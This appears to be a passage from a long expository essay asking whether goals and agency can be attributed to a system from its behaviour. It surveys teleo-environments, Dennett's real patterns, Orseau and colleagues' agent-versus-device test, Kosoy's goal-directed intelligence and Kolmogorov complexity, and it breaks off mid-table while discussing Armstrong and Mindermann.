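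At each time step in their framework, the system produces an action at the same time as its environment produces a sensor value, so an action can depend only on earlier sensor values. The observer attributes to the system a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that also outputs a signal of either "success" or "nothing" at each step. The system never receives this signal. The goal attributed to it is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once.

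The imagined environment stands for what the system believes about its surroundings, and the success signal stands for what it wants. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, just as a person may have false beliefs. McGregor and colleagues count a teleo-environment as a permissible description of the system's beliefs and goal if no policy has a higher probability of success in it than the system's own.

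They found that every system has at least one permissible description, though it may be trivial. One way to show this is with what they call the doom environment, in which success never occurs. Every policy has a success probability of 0 there, so every policy is optimal, as is also the case under Ng and Russell's zero reward.

A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one, so that anyone who knew the attributed beliefs and goal could work out what the system would do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random.

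To prove that every deterministic policy qualifies, they construct a testing environment for each one. For example, a box might press left on its first step, and afterwards press left if the last light was red and right if it was green. In its testing environment, each light is red or green with equal probability, and success occurs with probability 3/4 on every step. But as soon as the box presses a button its policy does not prescribe, the environment becomes the doom environment.

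If the box follows its policy, the probability that it has not yet succeeded after *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A rival might behave the same way, except that it presses right on the second step if the first light was red. In that case it has two chances to succeed before success becomes impossible, and it misses both with probability 1/16. The first light is red half the time, so the rival fails forever with probability 1/32. Any other departure from the policy that could show up in this environment also carries some risk of failure. The 3/4 chance of success on each step could be any probability strictly between 0 and 1. If success were certain on the first step, nothing the box did afterwards would matter, and many policies would tie.

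The other half of the proof shows that a policy that randomises is never uniquely optimal. Suppose a box tosses a coin on one step to decide whether to press the left or the right button. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities it would have if it always pressed left on that step and if it always pressed right. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, the coin-tossing box succeeds with probability 0.7, which is worse than always pressing right. An average cannot exceed both of the numbers it comes from, so one of the two fixed choices always does at least as well as tossing the coin.

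### A no-go result

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If an agent is anything that behaves optimally for some teleo-environment, then everything is an agent. If its policy must also be uniquely optimal, watching a system's behaviour only reveals whether it ever acts at random. McGregor and colleagues note that this challenges anyone who wants to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour, as Orseau, McGill and Legg had proposed to do.

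Determinism is also a poor guide to agency. A lectern that never moves has a policy that is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, but a person who sometimes tosses a coin to choose a restaurant does not.

The theorem depends on which policies are compared. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. The driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look alike and the driver cannot remember having passed any. A driver who always continues never leaves, and one who always turns off leaves too early. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the probability of leaving at the second is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1/2. Continuing with probability 1/2 is therefore uniquely optimal among drivers without memory, but a driver with memory could do better by counting the exits.

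Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in would not exclude silly attributions. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a teleo-environment fits a system now, an updated version of it will fit after the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. But the system must update as if it had also learned that it has not yet succeeded, even though it cannot see the success signal.

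This makes sense because only the first success counts. Suppose a system enters environment X if it succeeds on the first step and environment Y if it fails, and it cannot tell X from Y. In X, action A would bring another success, while in Y only action B brings success. Even if the system is in X with probability 0.9, it should choose B, because in X it has already achieved its goal and its action makes no difference. Requiring beliefs to follow evidence therefore excludes no deterministic system, as long as the system is compared with all possible policies.

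McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework determines only which attributions are consistent with a policy. It gives no way to rank them as better, more natural or more useful, whereas Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. For example, the framework permits attributing to a system the belief that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. They suspect that this attribution would rarely if ever help anyone understand a real agent. They think that considering the limits on what real agents can remember and compute may help solve this problem.

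### Interpreting internal states

These theorems concern only inputs and outputs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, proposed a stricter test that also takes into account what happens inside the system. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the state of the world directly but receives signals about it, and earns rewards that depend on the state and the action taken.

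Biehl and Virgo start from a machine with internal states, which determine its outputs and change when inputs arrive. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which consists of probabilities for the hidden states of a POMDP. When an input arrives, the machine's new internal state must correspond to the belief that Bayes' rule would give, and its output must be the best action for its current belief. They propose the term "agent" for the machine together with such an interpretation.

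In their example, the internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, which is interpreted as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine outputs 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Suppose *m* is 0, meaning the machine is certain that the world is in the second state. According to the attributed POMDP, the world is then equally likely to be in either state at the next step, and the machine receives input 1 with probability 1/5 in the first state and 3/5 in the second. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives the first state a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. The machine's rule for updating its state also moves *m* from 0 to 1/4, as the interpretation requires. If *m* moved to 0.9 instead, this interpretation would fail.

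The machine's internal workings limit what an observer can attribute to it. But the POMDP the observer attributes to it need not match its real surroundings, and the POMDP's hidden states and rewards may exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo even allow a machine with no outputs to be interpreted as believing that it influences the world.

This freedom revives the triviality charge for deterministic machines. Suppose a machine's internal state determines its output and, together with the input, determines its next state, as in a simple thermostat. An observer can attribute to the machine the belief that the world has a hidden state that is always identical to the machine's own and changes in the same way. The observer can also assume that the world rewards the machine for whatever output it actually gives in each state. The machine's beliefs then always change correctly and its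 outputs always earn the greatest possible reward, so both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions hold.

### Nine cells and four corners

All these results depend on how much freedom the observer has. The observer can make the fitted utility function score whole histories in any way. The teleo-environment theorems also let the observer choose the system's beliefs about its environment. Inverse reinforcement learning usually gives the observer less freedom, as McGregor and colleagues point out, because it takes the environment as known and infers only the reward. When the observer's choices are limited more tightly, most policies fit no goal.

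Suppose a walker moves around a three-by-three grid. In each cell it can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. To keep the numbers manageable, assume its move depends only on the cell it is in. With four possible moves in each of nine cells, the walker has 4⁹ = 262,144 possible policies.

We can now allow only four goals, one for each corner. A policy fits a corner if it takes the walker there from every other cell in the fewest possible moves. For the top left corner, the walker must go left from the two other cells in the top row and up from the two other cells in the left column. In each of the remaining four cells it can go either left or up. The policy can assign any of the four moves to the corner itself, because the run ends when the walker arrives. This gives 2⁴ × 4 = 64 policies, and each of the other corners also has 64.

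No policy fits two corners. If the corners are on the same side of the grid, the walker would have to move in opposite directions from the cell between them, and if they are diagonally opposite, no single move from the centre would suit both. So exactly 256 policies, or one in 1,024, fit a corner, and the other 261,888 fit none. One observation can rule out every goal on the list. For example, a walker that pushes up against the wall from the middle of the top row is not taking a shortest route to any corner.

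An observer can loosen this restriction by allowing more goals. If all nine cells may be goals, at most 9 × 64 = 576 policies fit one of them, which is only about 0.2% of the total. The observer can remove the restriction entirely by giving the walker a point each time it makes the move its policy prescribes, because all 262,144 policies then fit.

The other way is to keep a single goal, such as reaching the top left corner, and choose the walker's beliefs freely. The observer can suppose that the walker believes, in every other cell, that its prescribed move will take it straight to that corner and that any other move will leave it where it is. All 262,144 policies are then rational ways of trying to reach the same corner. Even a walker that keeps pushing against the opposite wall is acting rationally on mistaken beliefs about where its moves lead.

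The triviality charge is therefore true only if the observer has enough freedom in choosing goals or beliefs. Restricting that freedom answers the charge, but then someone has to justify the restrictions. If a walker on a nine-cell grid always takes the shortest route to the centre, an observer who allows only corners as goals will find none that fits its behaviour, but an observer who allows any cell will find one. The two observers may agree about the grid and the walker's policy, yet disagree about whether the walker is pursuing a goal.

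## Does a shorter description show that an agent is real?

The two observers of the nine-cell grid disagree because they have drawn up different lists of goals. They could instead allow every goal but count the length of its description against it. "Reach the top left corner" has a short description, while a goal that copies out a whole policy usually takes at least as long to describe as the policy itself. According to the *compression reply*, which builds on this idea, a goal is really there only if citing it makes the description of the behaviour shorter.

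### Bars in the noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used the length of descriptions to defend what he called a mild realism about beliefs, the view that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are. Some other philosophers held that beliefs are structures in the brain, as real as viruses, and others expected neuroscience to show that there are no beliefs at all. Dennett began his argument with a much simpler kind of pattern than belief.

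He printed six pictures, frames A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row his program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, making five black bars. It also printed some dots in the wrong color at random, from 1% in frame D to 50% in frame F. The bars are obvious in frame D, but nobody can see them in frame F.

Dennett decides whether the bars are really there by imagining that a frame has to be sent to somebody else. The sender can always use the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counts a frame as random if no description of it is shorter than the bit map. A pattern in the frame is real if a shorter one exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

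One way to shorten the message is to describe the bars and then list the wrong dots. Dennett doesn't calculate how much this saves. Any number up to 900 fits into 10 bits, so listing the nine wrong dots in frame D takes 90 bits. In frame B, where 10% of the dots are wrong, the same method takes 900 bits for the exceptions alone and saves nothing. A better method is to number all the possible sets of 90 dots and send the number of the set that matches the wrong dots, which takes about 418 bits.

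| Frame | Share of wrong dots | Wrong dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits to pick out the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 70 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 418 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 725 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 818 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 895 |

The sender needs a few dozen more bits to describe the bars and say how many dots are wrong. By the better method, the bars are a real pattern in frames A to E, but in frame F the message is slightly longer than the bit map. A sender who knew only the first method would find a shorter description only in frame D. The bars in the other four frames would still be real, because the criterion is whether a shorter description exists, not whether this sender has found it.

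Dennett also considers cheating by sending only a frame's name. The message "F" is very short and identifies frame F exactly, but only if the receiver already has a list of what the names stand for. A system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names as long as the bit map. The same problem applies to the fitted utility function, because "do whatever this policy prescribes" is a short description of a goal only for someone who already has the policy.

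### Jones, Brown and Ella

On this criterion, a pattern can be real even if nobody notices it. Frame B would look random to us if someone rewrote it in hexadecimal (base 16), and creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that we miss. So the pattern in human behaviour is real even if a Martian has no use for it.

However, the same data may contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series like frame E. Jones bets on the bars and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, perhaps richer, because his simpler rule lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and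 the other wrong.

Message length alone could settle this dispute if Brown and Jones both had to send an exact copy of the frame. Specifying Brown's 45 exceptions takes about 254 bits, and specifying Jones's 297 takes about 818, so Brown's message is shorter unless his rule takes about 560 more bits to state than Jones's. The tie arises because gamblers don't need exact copies. They have to weigh errors against effort, and how much each matters depends on the gambler.

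Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a woman named Ella from the intentional stance. They credit her with slightly different beliefs and desires, so their predictions usually agree but sometimes don't, and each is sometimes right when they disagree. They may even disagree about whether she will take her own life. If she does, as Brown predicted, Jones can treat the event as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If neither can find any regularity in his own failures, Dennett says, there are "two different, but equally real, patterns", and the choice between them is up to the observer.

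Dennett doesn't accept every interpretation. If someone can save a theory about Ella only by supposing that she mistook the bullets in the gun for foil-wrapped chocolates, they have got her wrong. His concession also concerns *which* beliefs and desires Ella has. Brown and Jones both predict her much better with the intentional stance than without it, so they don't disagree about whether she is an agent. The relativity charge therefore succeeds, at most, against their claims about what she believes and wants.

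### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's third example is a configuration in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off in steps under a single rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. One can build a general-purpose computer out of these cells and program it to play chess against itself. An observer who knows this can predict what the configuration will do by looking for a good chess move, whereas an observer using only the rule would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

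Dennett calls this a stupendous compression, but it mainly saves the chess-minded observer calculation. The rule and the starting position determine every later state, so together they describe the whole game exactly and far more briefly than a bit map of its history. If a description only had to be shorter than the bit map, the physical stance would do very well here. The intentional stance gives a less detailed description that takes far less calculation to use. Anyone who bases an account of agency on compression therefore has to specify whether they are measuring the length of a description or the calculation needed to get a prediction from it.

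The observer also has to interpret what happens on the grid as chess moves, and an observer free to choose any interpretation could find chess almost anywhere, as Searle found WordStar in his wall. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes the stricter criterion that a system instantiates a pattern well only if a short program can compute the interpretation. Searle's wall would presumably fail, because his interpretation has to match the molecules to the program separately at every moment.

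### How rarely a goal saves anything

If descriptions of goals must be short, most policies have no suitable goal. One can prove this by counting. Suppose each policy takes *n* bits to write down. For the box that sees a light and presses a button three times, a policy assigns one of two buttons to each of 42 possible histories, so *n* is 42. Suppose also that the observer has a fixed planner, a procedure that turns any description of a goal into one policy and breaks ties by a set rule. The descriptions of goals are also strings of bits.

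A description at least *m* bits shorter than the policy has at most *n* − *m* bits. There is one string of length zero, and there are two of length one, four of length two, and so on, which makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁺¹ − 1

strings altogether. Each of them gives at most one policy, and there are 2ⁿ policies. So the share of policies with a goal description at least *m* bits shorter than *n* is less than 2¹⁻ᵐ. For a saving of 20 bits, that is one in 524,288, or about two in a million. At most 8,388,607 of the box's 4.4 trillion policies have a goal that saves so much.

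The proof makes no assumption about how clever the planner is or how strange the goals are, so an observer can allow every goal and still find that almost no policy can be specified by a short one. This answers the triviality charge, which merely showing that behaviour fits some goal cannot do. If someone tossed a coin 42 times to choose the box's policy, the fitted utility function would need all 42 results plus an instruction to follow them, so it would almost certainly be no shorter than a direct description of the policy.

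Taking description length into account also changes the dispute about the nine-cell grid. Listing a policy's moves takes 18 bits, because the walker has four possible moves in each of nine cells. An observer who allows only corners as goals needs two bits to name one and six more to pick out one of the 64 policies that take a shortest route to it, which saves 10 bits. An observer who allows all nine cells needs four bits to name a goal. Sixty-four policies also take a shortest route to the centre, so this observer can describe any of them in 10 bits, which saves 8. The first observer can now allow the centre as a goal by using two more bits to name it, and both can agree that a walker heading there has a goal.

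The proof requires the observer to fix the planner before seeing the behaviour. Otherwise the observer could build a planner that returned the coin-tossed policy in response to a single digit. The choice of language for describing goals has the same problem. The description must also include any unusual beliefs, because the observer could otherwise give the walker a goal with a short description and encode the policy in false beliefs about every cell.

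The counting argument doesn't depend on any feature of goals, so short descriptions of other kinds are just as rare. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most lookup tables, which list an output for every input, are incompressible. A policy produced by reinforcement learning, by contrast, comes from a training algorithm and a reward. But a policy of always pressing left also has a very short description, and it hardly looks like the pursuit of a goal. Saying that the lectern wants to stay put is shorter than listing what it would do in every situation, but so is saying that it never moves. Agency must therefore require a goal that also does better than the best *device description*, which maps inputs directly to outputs without mentioning a goal.

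### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They introduce it with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws are a simpler explanation of a falling stone than a desire to reach the ground, because the desire would still leave its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that played the board game go, included a neural network that could play strongly by merely reacting to the position on the board. A device description of this network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short.

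The method considers many possible devices and many possible agents. Each device *d* is a rule that gives a probability to every output after every history. The observer gives it a weight w(*d*), and the weights add up to 1. For a trajectory with inputs *x* and outputs *y*, the device mixture is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices give to those outputs:

M_device(*y* | *x*) = sum over all devices *d* of w(*d*) × *d*(*y* | *x*)

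For agents, the observer gives a weight to each utility function *u* and works out a policy π_u that pursues it, allowing for some mistakes. The agent mixture is then:

M_agent(*y* | *x*) = sum over all utility functions *u* of w(*u*) × π_u(*y* | *x*)

Before seeing any behaviour, Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

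P(agent | *x*, *y*) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent)

This is a form of the compression reply because probabilities correspond to description lengths. In the best code, an event with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so the mixture that makes the behaviour more probable also gives the shorter description of it. Orseau and colleagues report their results as −ln *p*, using natural logarithms. A lower number is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the mixture with the lower number by about 2.72.

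The weights keep goals fitted to the behaviour from scoring better than guesses. In the ideal version of the test, a description of length ℓ gets weight 2⁻ℓ, so a utility function that copies out 42 coin tosses starts with a weight of at most one in 4.4 trillion. It predicts the behaviour perfectly, but after weighting it scores no better than pure guessing, which also gives the 42 results a probability of one in 4.4 trillion.

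### Four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The system moves up, down, left or right. To test different kinds of behaviour, the experimenter can make it follow any path.

A device in this world can respond only to its own last move and the cell it is facing, which may be a wall, empty or occupied by a balloon of one of the four colours. Four moves and six kinds of cell make 24 contexts. A device table assigns one move to each context, so there are 4²⁴ tables, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Devices may also depart from their tables. In effect, the device mixture starts by giving each move a probability of 1/4 and raises it for moves that the system repeats. If the system has made the same move on all *k* of its visits to a context, the mixture gives that move a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 4) on the next visit,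 which is 11/14 after ten visits.

An agent in this world wants to reach one of the four balloons, and the calculation assumes it knows the whole map. It takes the best move with some fixed probability and otherwise takes one of the other moves. The observer starts by treating all values of that probability as equally likely. If there is one best move at each of ten steps and the system always takes it, the path has a probability of 1/11 under the right goal. With a single mistake, this falls to 1/330.

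| Path | Device | Agent | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

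The system that went straight to the magenta balloon scored 18.16 as a device and 11.31 as an agent. The difference of 6.85 is a factor of about 940 (e^6.85) in favour of the agent, and means that the goal shortens the description by just under 10 bits. An observer who started with the test's even odds would now be almost certain that the system was an agent, but one who had thought that only one system in a thousand was an agent would still put the chance slightly below one half.

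The route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it is much stronger evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta balloon. This is because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a device that sees only one cell ahead would be unlikely to find it. So the probability that a system is an agent doesn't measure how well the system pursues its goal.

One might say that the wall-following system wants to avoid walls, but Orseau and colleagues think it stops looking like an agent once somebody describes it by the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The table doesn't compare that rule with the goal of avoiding walls, because the observer's list of goals included only the four balloons. If the list had included a goal about walls, the agent score would probably have been better than 45.55, though perhaps still worse than 20.09.

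When a test has only two possible answers, a high probability for one may mean only that the other did worse. Over 100 steps of the random path, an observer who gave every move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.63, which is better than either mixture. Neither the device description nor the agent description captures a pattern in the path, but the test still gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device. Someone who wants to know whether either description is any good has to look at the scores themselves.

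### A change of goal

In another trial, the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. An observer who assumes that an agent keeps the same goal throughout would take this path as evidence against agency. The device mixture scores 64.49 and the agent mixture 92.14, so for this observer the odds are about a trillion to one that the system is a device.

Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to change their goals, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent score improves from 92.14 to 30.30. The odds are now about 700 trillion to one that the same system, on the same path, is an agent.

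The second observer's argument is reasonable, since people do change their minds, and the method adds a penalty for each change. A switch at step *t* adds about ln(*t* + 1) + ln 4 to the score, or about 4.4 at step 20. Guessing a move at random adds only ln 4, or about 1.4, so an observer who explained every move by a new goal would do worse than one who guessed. Dennett's original procedure let observers revise a system's desires after every failed prediction without penalty. For an agent that never changes its goal, allowing for changes adds at most ln(*t* + 1) to the score by step *t*, or about 3.7 at step 40.

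But nothing in the trajectory required the first observer to include agents that change their minds. McGregor and colleagues point out that such tests assume the classes of agents and non-agents are already well defined. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer. They call their definition relative in the subtitle, and say that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Their test is therefore a good answer to the triviality charge, but they concede the relativity charge.

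### When computing is free

Orseau and colleagues recognise a further problem with the ideal version of the test. Instead of 24-line tables, this version considers every device that a computer program could describe, and some of these programs contain a planner. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device that runs this planner on the agent's goal. The agent description is shorter than this device description only by the length of the planner, and that limit stays fixed however long the observer watches and however cleverly the system behaves.

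Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing descriptions for computing time as well as length. A device that has to plan then receives a larger penalty. But an agent description receives no penalty for planning, because the test itself calculates the best moves, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a handicap for agents, such as giving a utility function of length ℓ the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). This is only an example, and they don't derive the factor of two. In a borderline case such as the thermostat, the size of the handicap could determine whether the test classifies it as an agent.

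### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents for AI safety, starts from the fitted utility function and sets out to exclude it. She asks how hard it would be to do as well as the system does. On her definition, a policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if an observer can find some beliefs and a utility function *U* such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by those beliefs and *U*, satisfies

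K(π′) ≥ D + K(*U*) + *g*

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. D measures how far the ascribed beliefs depart from a standard starting point that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses about the world. If the beliefs and the goal together take 300 bits, and the shortest program that performs as well as the system is 1,000 bits long, then *g* is 700.

The fitted utility function now gives a score of about zero, because it is roughly as long as the policy it copies, and that policy is itself one of those that do at least as well. A reward of zero fails because every policy does equally well, including always pressing left, which takes only a few bits to describe. The lectern fails because "never move" is a very short program that perfectly achieves the goal of staying put. Kosoy also penalizes odd beliefs through D, so an observer can't get around the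 measure by encoding the policy in the beliefs.

Because the condition covers *every* policy that does as well, a system can't get a high score through useless complications. Suppose a walker goes to the top left corner while humming a tune that someone composed by tossing coins. A program for the walker's whole policy would be long, because it would have to include the tune. But a silent walker reaches the corner just as well with a short program, so the tune adds nothing to *g*.

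When Kosoy first proposed the definition, she thought it could not work if it counted only description length. An ideal policy can be described as "the best policy for these beliefs and this goal", which is only slightly longer than the descriptions of the beliefs and the goal. For example, a short program could in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation of the game, so even a perfect player would get a low score. But no real computer could finish the search.

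Kosoy therefore proposed measuring complexity as a weighted sum of five parts, with weights she calls prices. The parts are the length of the program that builds the system, the time and memory needed to build it, and the time and memory the system needs to run. For a machine that learns, building corresponds to training. The measure uses the logarithms of the times, so searching through every string of *n* bits adds about as much complexity as storing *n* bits. Under this measure the exhaustive chess program is very complex, so a fast program that plays well can score highly.

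Kosoy later concluded that the version based on length alone is also well defined. Her standard starting point for beliefs is a mixture of all computable hypotheses, which no program can compute exactly, so a program can't simply look up the best policy. Strangely, though, this version implies that a perfectly goal-directed policy, one that no program could match, could not run on any computer. She also thinks it is possible to prove that a computable random process is very unlikely to produce a policy with a large *g*. Such a proof would extend the counting argument from goals that save bits to goals that are hard to achieve.

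A reader raised a similar difficulty for a later version of the measure in a discussion of Kosoy's survey of this research, *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023). Programs that explicitly search for the best action can be very short, and a few symbols can specify an enormous amount of searching. So a system that pursues its goal extremely well might get a low score. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this. She expects the version with unlimited computing to be only a toy model, and says a realistic version would have to account for how much computation is used.

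Someone then has to set the penalties for using computation, and these will differ between observers. A Martian with almost unlimited computing power would set them close to zero. A human chess champion might then get a low score, because exhaustive search would do as well with little penalty. With penalties set by humans, the same champion might score highly. According to Kosoy, raising the penalties can lower a system's score by no more than a constant, so whatever scores very highly for the Martian also scores highly for us, but the reverse need not hold. The Martian and the human would use different scores, but they would have no reason to disagree about what the champion scores under either set of penalties.

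## Who chooses the language in which descriptions are measured?

A Martian and a human who give computation different weights can agree on a chess champion's score under each weighting, but only if they measure descriptions in the same language. "Win at chess" takes three words in English because English speakers have already learned the rules, but the same goal might take several pages to describe in a language with no word for the game. An observer who can choose the language may therefore be able to choose which systems count as agents.

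### The invariance theorem

Kosoy's K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. It depends on the programming language, so K_L(*x*) stands for the complexity of an object *x* in a language L. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s, along with a theorem that limits how much the language matters. The *invariance theorem* applies to any two languages A and B that can express every computation. For some constant *c* and every object *x*,

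|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The proof puts an interpreter, a program in A that can run any program in B, in front of the shortest program for *x* in B. Together they form a program in A that prints *x* and is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every *x*. Exchanging A and B proves the other half of the theorem, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calculates the constant for one standard universal machine as twice the length of the other machine's number in a list of all machines, plus one. If that number takes 40 bits to write, the constant is 81 bits.

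*Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) reports that Kolmogorov doubted anyone could pick out one language without "explicit arbitrariness". But he expected the complexity estimates from reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, a difference that would hardly matter for a text as complex as *War and Peace*.

The choice of language matters a lot for small systems. The goal of reaching the magenta balloon shortened the description of a path by just under 10 bits. Suppose two observers use different languages, and an interpreter for either language written in the other takes 100 bits. Switching languages can lengthen the agent description by up to 100 bits and shorten the device description by up to 100, so the agent description is certain to remain shorter only if it was shorter by more than 200 bits to begin with.

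An observer can also design a language to get a particular answer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the trick of giving one long program a very short code. Suppose that in language A the best agent description of some system takes 300 bits and the best device description takes 320. The agent description is 20 bits shorter, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one in its favor. In language B, the program "0" prints that device description, and every other program is a "1" followed by a program in A. The device description now takes 1 bit and the agent description takes 301, so the device description is 300 bits shorter. The invariance theorem still holds, because an interpreter for B has to contain the 320-bit description that "0" stands for.

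### The interpreter bound

The description language also limits how strong the evidence for agency can be, because the ideal version of Orseau and colleagues' test allows devices that contain a planner.

Suppose the planner is a program of *c* bits that takes any utility function *u* and produces the policy π_u. If describing *u* takes ℓ(*u*) bits, the device "run the planner on *u*" takes ℓ(*u*) + *c* bits and gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*u*) − *c*). The device mixture contains one such device for every goal, so

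M_device ≥ sum over all *u* of 2^(−ℓ(*u*) − *c*) × π_u(*y* | *x*) = 2⁻ᶜ × M_agent

Dividing both sides by 2⁻ᶜ × M_device gives

M_agent / M_device ≤ 2ᶜ

If the observer starts with even odds, the odds in favour of "agent" can therefore never exceed 2ᶜ, however long the observer watches. For example, if the device language has a built-in planning command that takes 10 bits, the odds can never exceed 1,024 to 1. An observer who began by thinking that one system in a thousand was an agent could never put the chance above about one half, however purposefully the system behaved.

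In an ordinary programming language a planner might take 1,000 bits, and a limit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 would never matter in practice. But the size of the limit depends on the language. The agent description leads only because the test supplies the planner without counting its length, while a device description has to include its own. If an observer counted the planner in both descriptions, the lead would disappear.

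The fitted utility function sets a limit in the other direction. An observer can turn the description of any device that never acts at random into a goal by adding a short instruction, of *c*′ bits, to the effect of "do what this device would do". If D is the length of the shortest device description of such a system and G is the length of its shortest agent description, then

G − *c*′ ≤ D ≤ G + *c*

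If every computable device and every computable goal is allowed, describing a system as a device and describing it as an agent with a goal take the same length up to a constant, whether the system is a lectern or a chess champion. Under the invariance theorem, switching from one universal language to another can also change description lengths by a constant, so the choice of language can determine which description is shorter.

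The natural remedy is to remove programs that contain planners from the list of devices, since a device description is not supposed to mention a goal. But this requires a way to tell which programs contain a goal, which is much like the problem the test was meant to solve. The balloon experiments avoided this difficulty by allowing only devices that look one cell ahead.

### Charging for time

The penalty for computing time that Orseau and colleagues suggest is a *speed prior*, an idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber. The effect is easiest to see with Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This measure divides the weight of a device that takes *t* steps by *t*, which raises the limit on the odds from 2ᶜ to about 2ᶜ × *t*.

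A speed prior weakens the interpreter bound because it makes the penalty for describing an agent as a device grow with the difficulty of the planning, instead of staying fixed. Suppose a planner searches a grid by trying every sequence of moves, with four possible moves at each step. Looking 20 moves ahead means checking 4²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, which adds 40 bits to the device description. Looking 200 moves ahead adds 400 bits.

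But agent descriptions still add no bits for planning, and an observer can exploit this. Suppose a 200-bit program takes 2⁶⁰ steps to print a sequence of digits. Its description as a device comes to 260 bits, 200 for the program and 60 for the running time. The observer can instead describe it as an agent that wants to print whatever this program would print. If the extra wording takes 20 bits, the agent description comes to only 220 bits. Any slow enough calculation can be made to look like an agent this way.

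Orseau and colleagues propose a handicap for agents that counts the length of a goal twice. The slow calculation then takes 440 bits to describe as an agent and 260 as a device, so it is correctly classified as a device. But suppose a genuine agent has a 220-bit goal and its best device description is 400 bits long. Its goal now counts as 440 bits, so it is classified as a device too, even though the goal made the description 180 bits shorter. Counting the goal one and a half times (330 bits) would classify both systems correctly, but other systems would need other factors.

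### Planners and rewards

In the cases so far, the observer knew how a system gets from its goal to its actions. With people, the observer has to infer this along with the goal, because people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a preference for short descriptions would be enough to infer both.

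Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function scores actions in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, biases and carelessness. A pair is compatible with the person's policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer cannot help.

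For any reward function whatever, some planner makes the pair compatible. Three of the resulting pairs are obviously wrong but very easy to describe:

| Planner | Reward | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
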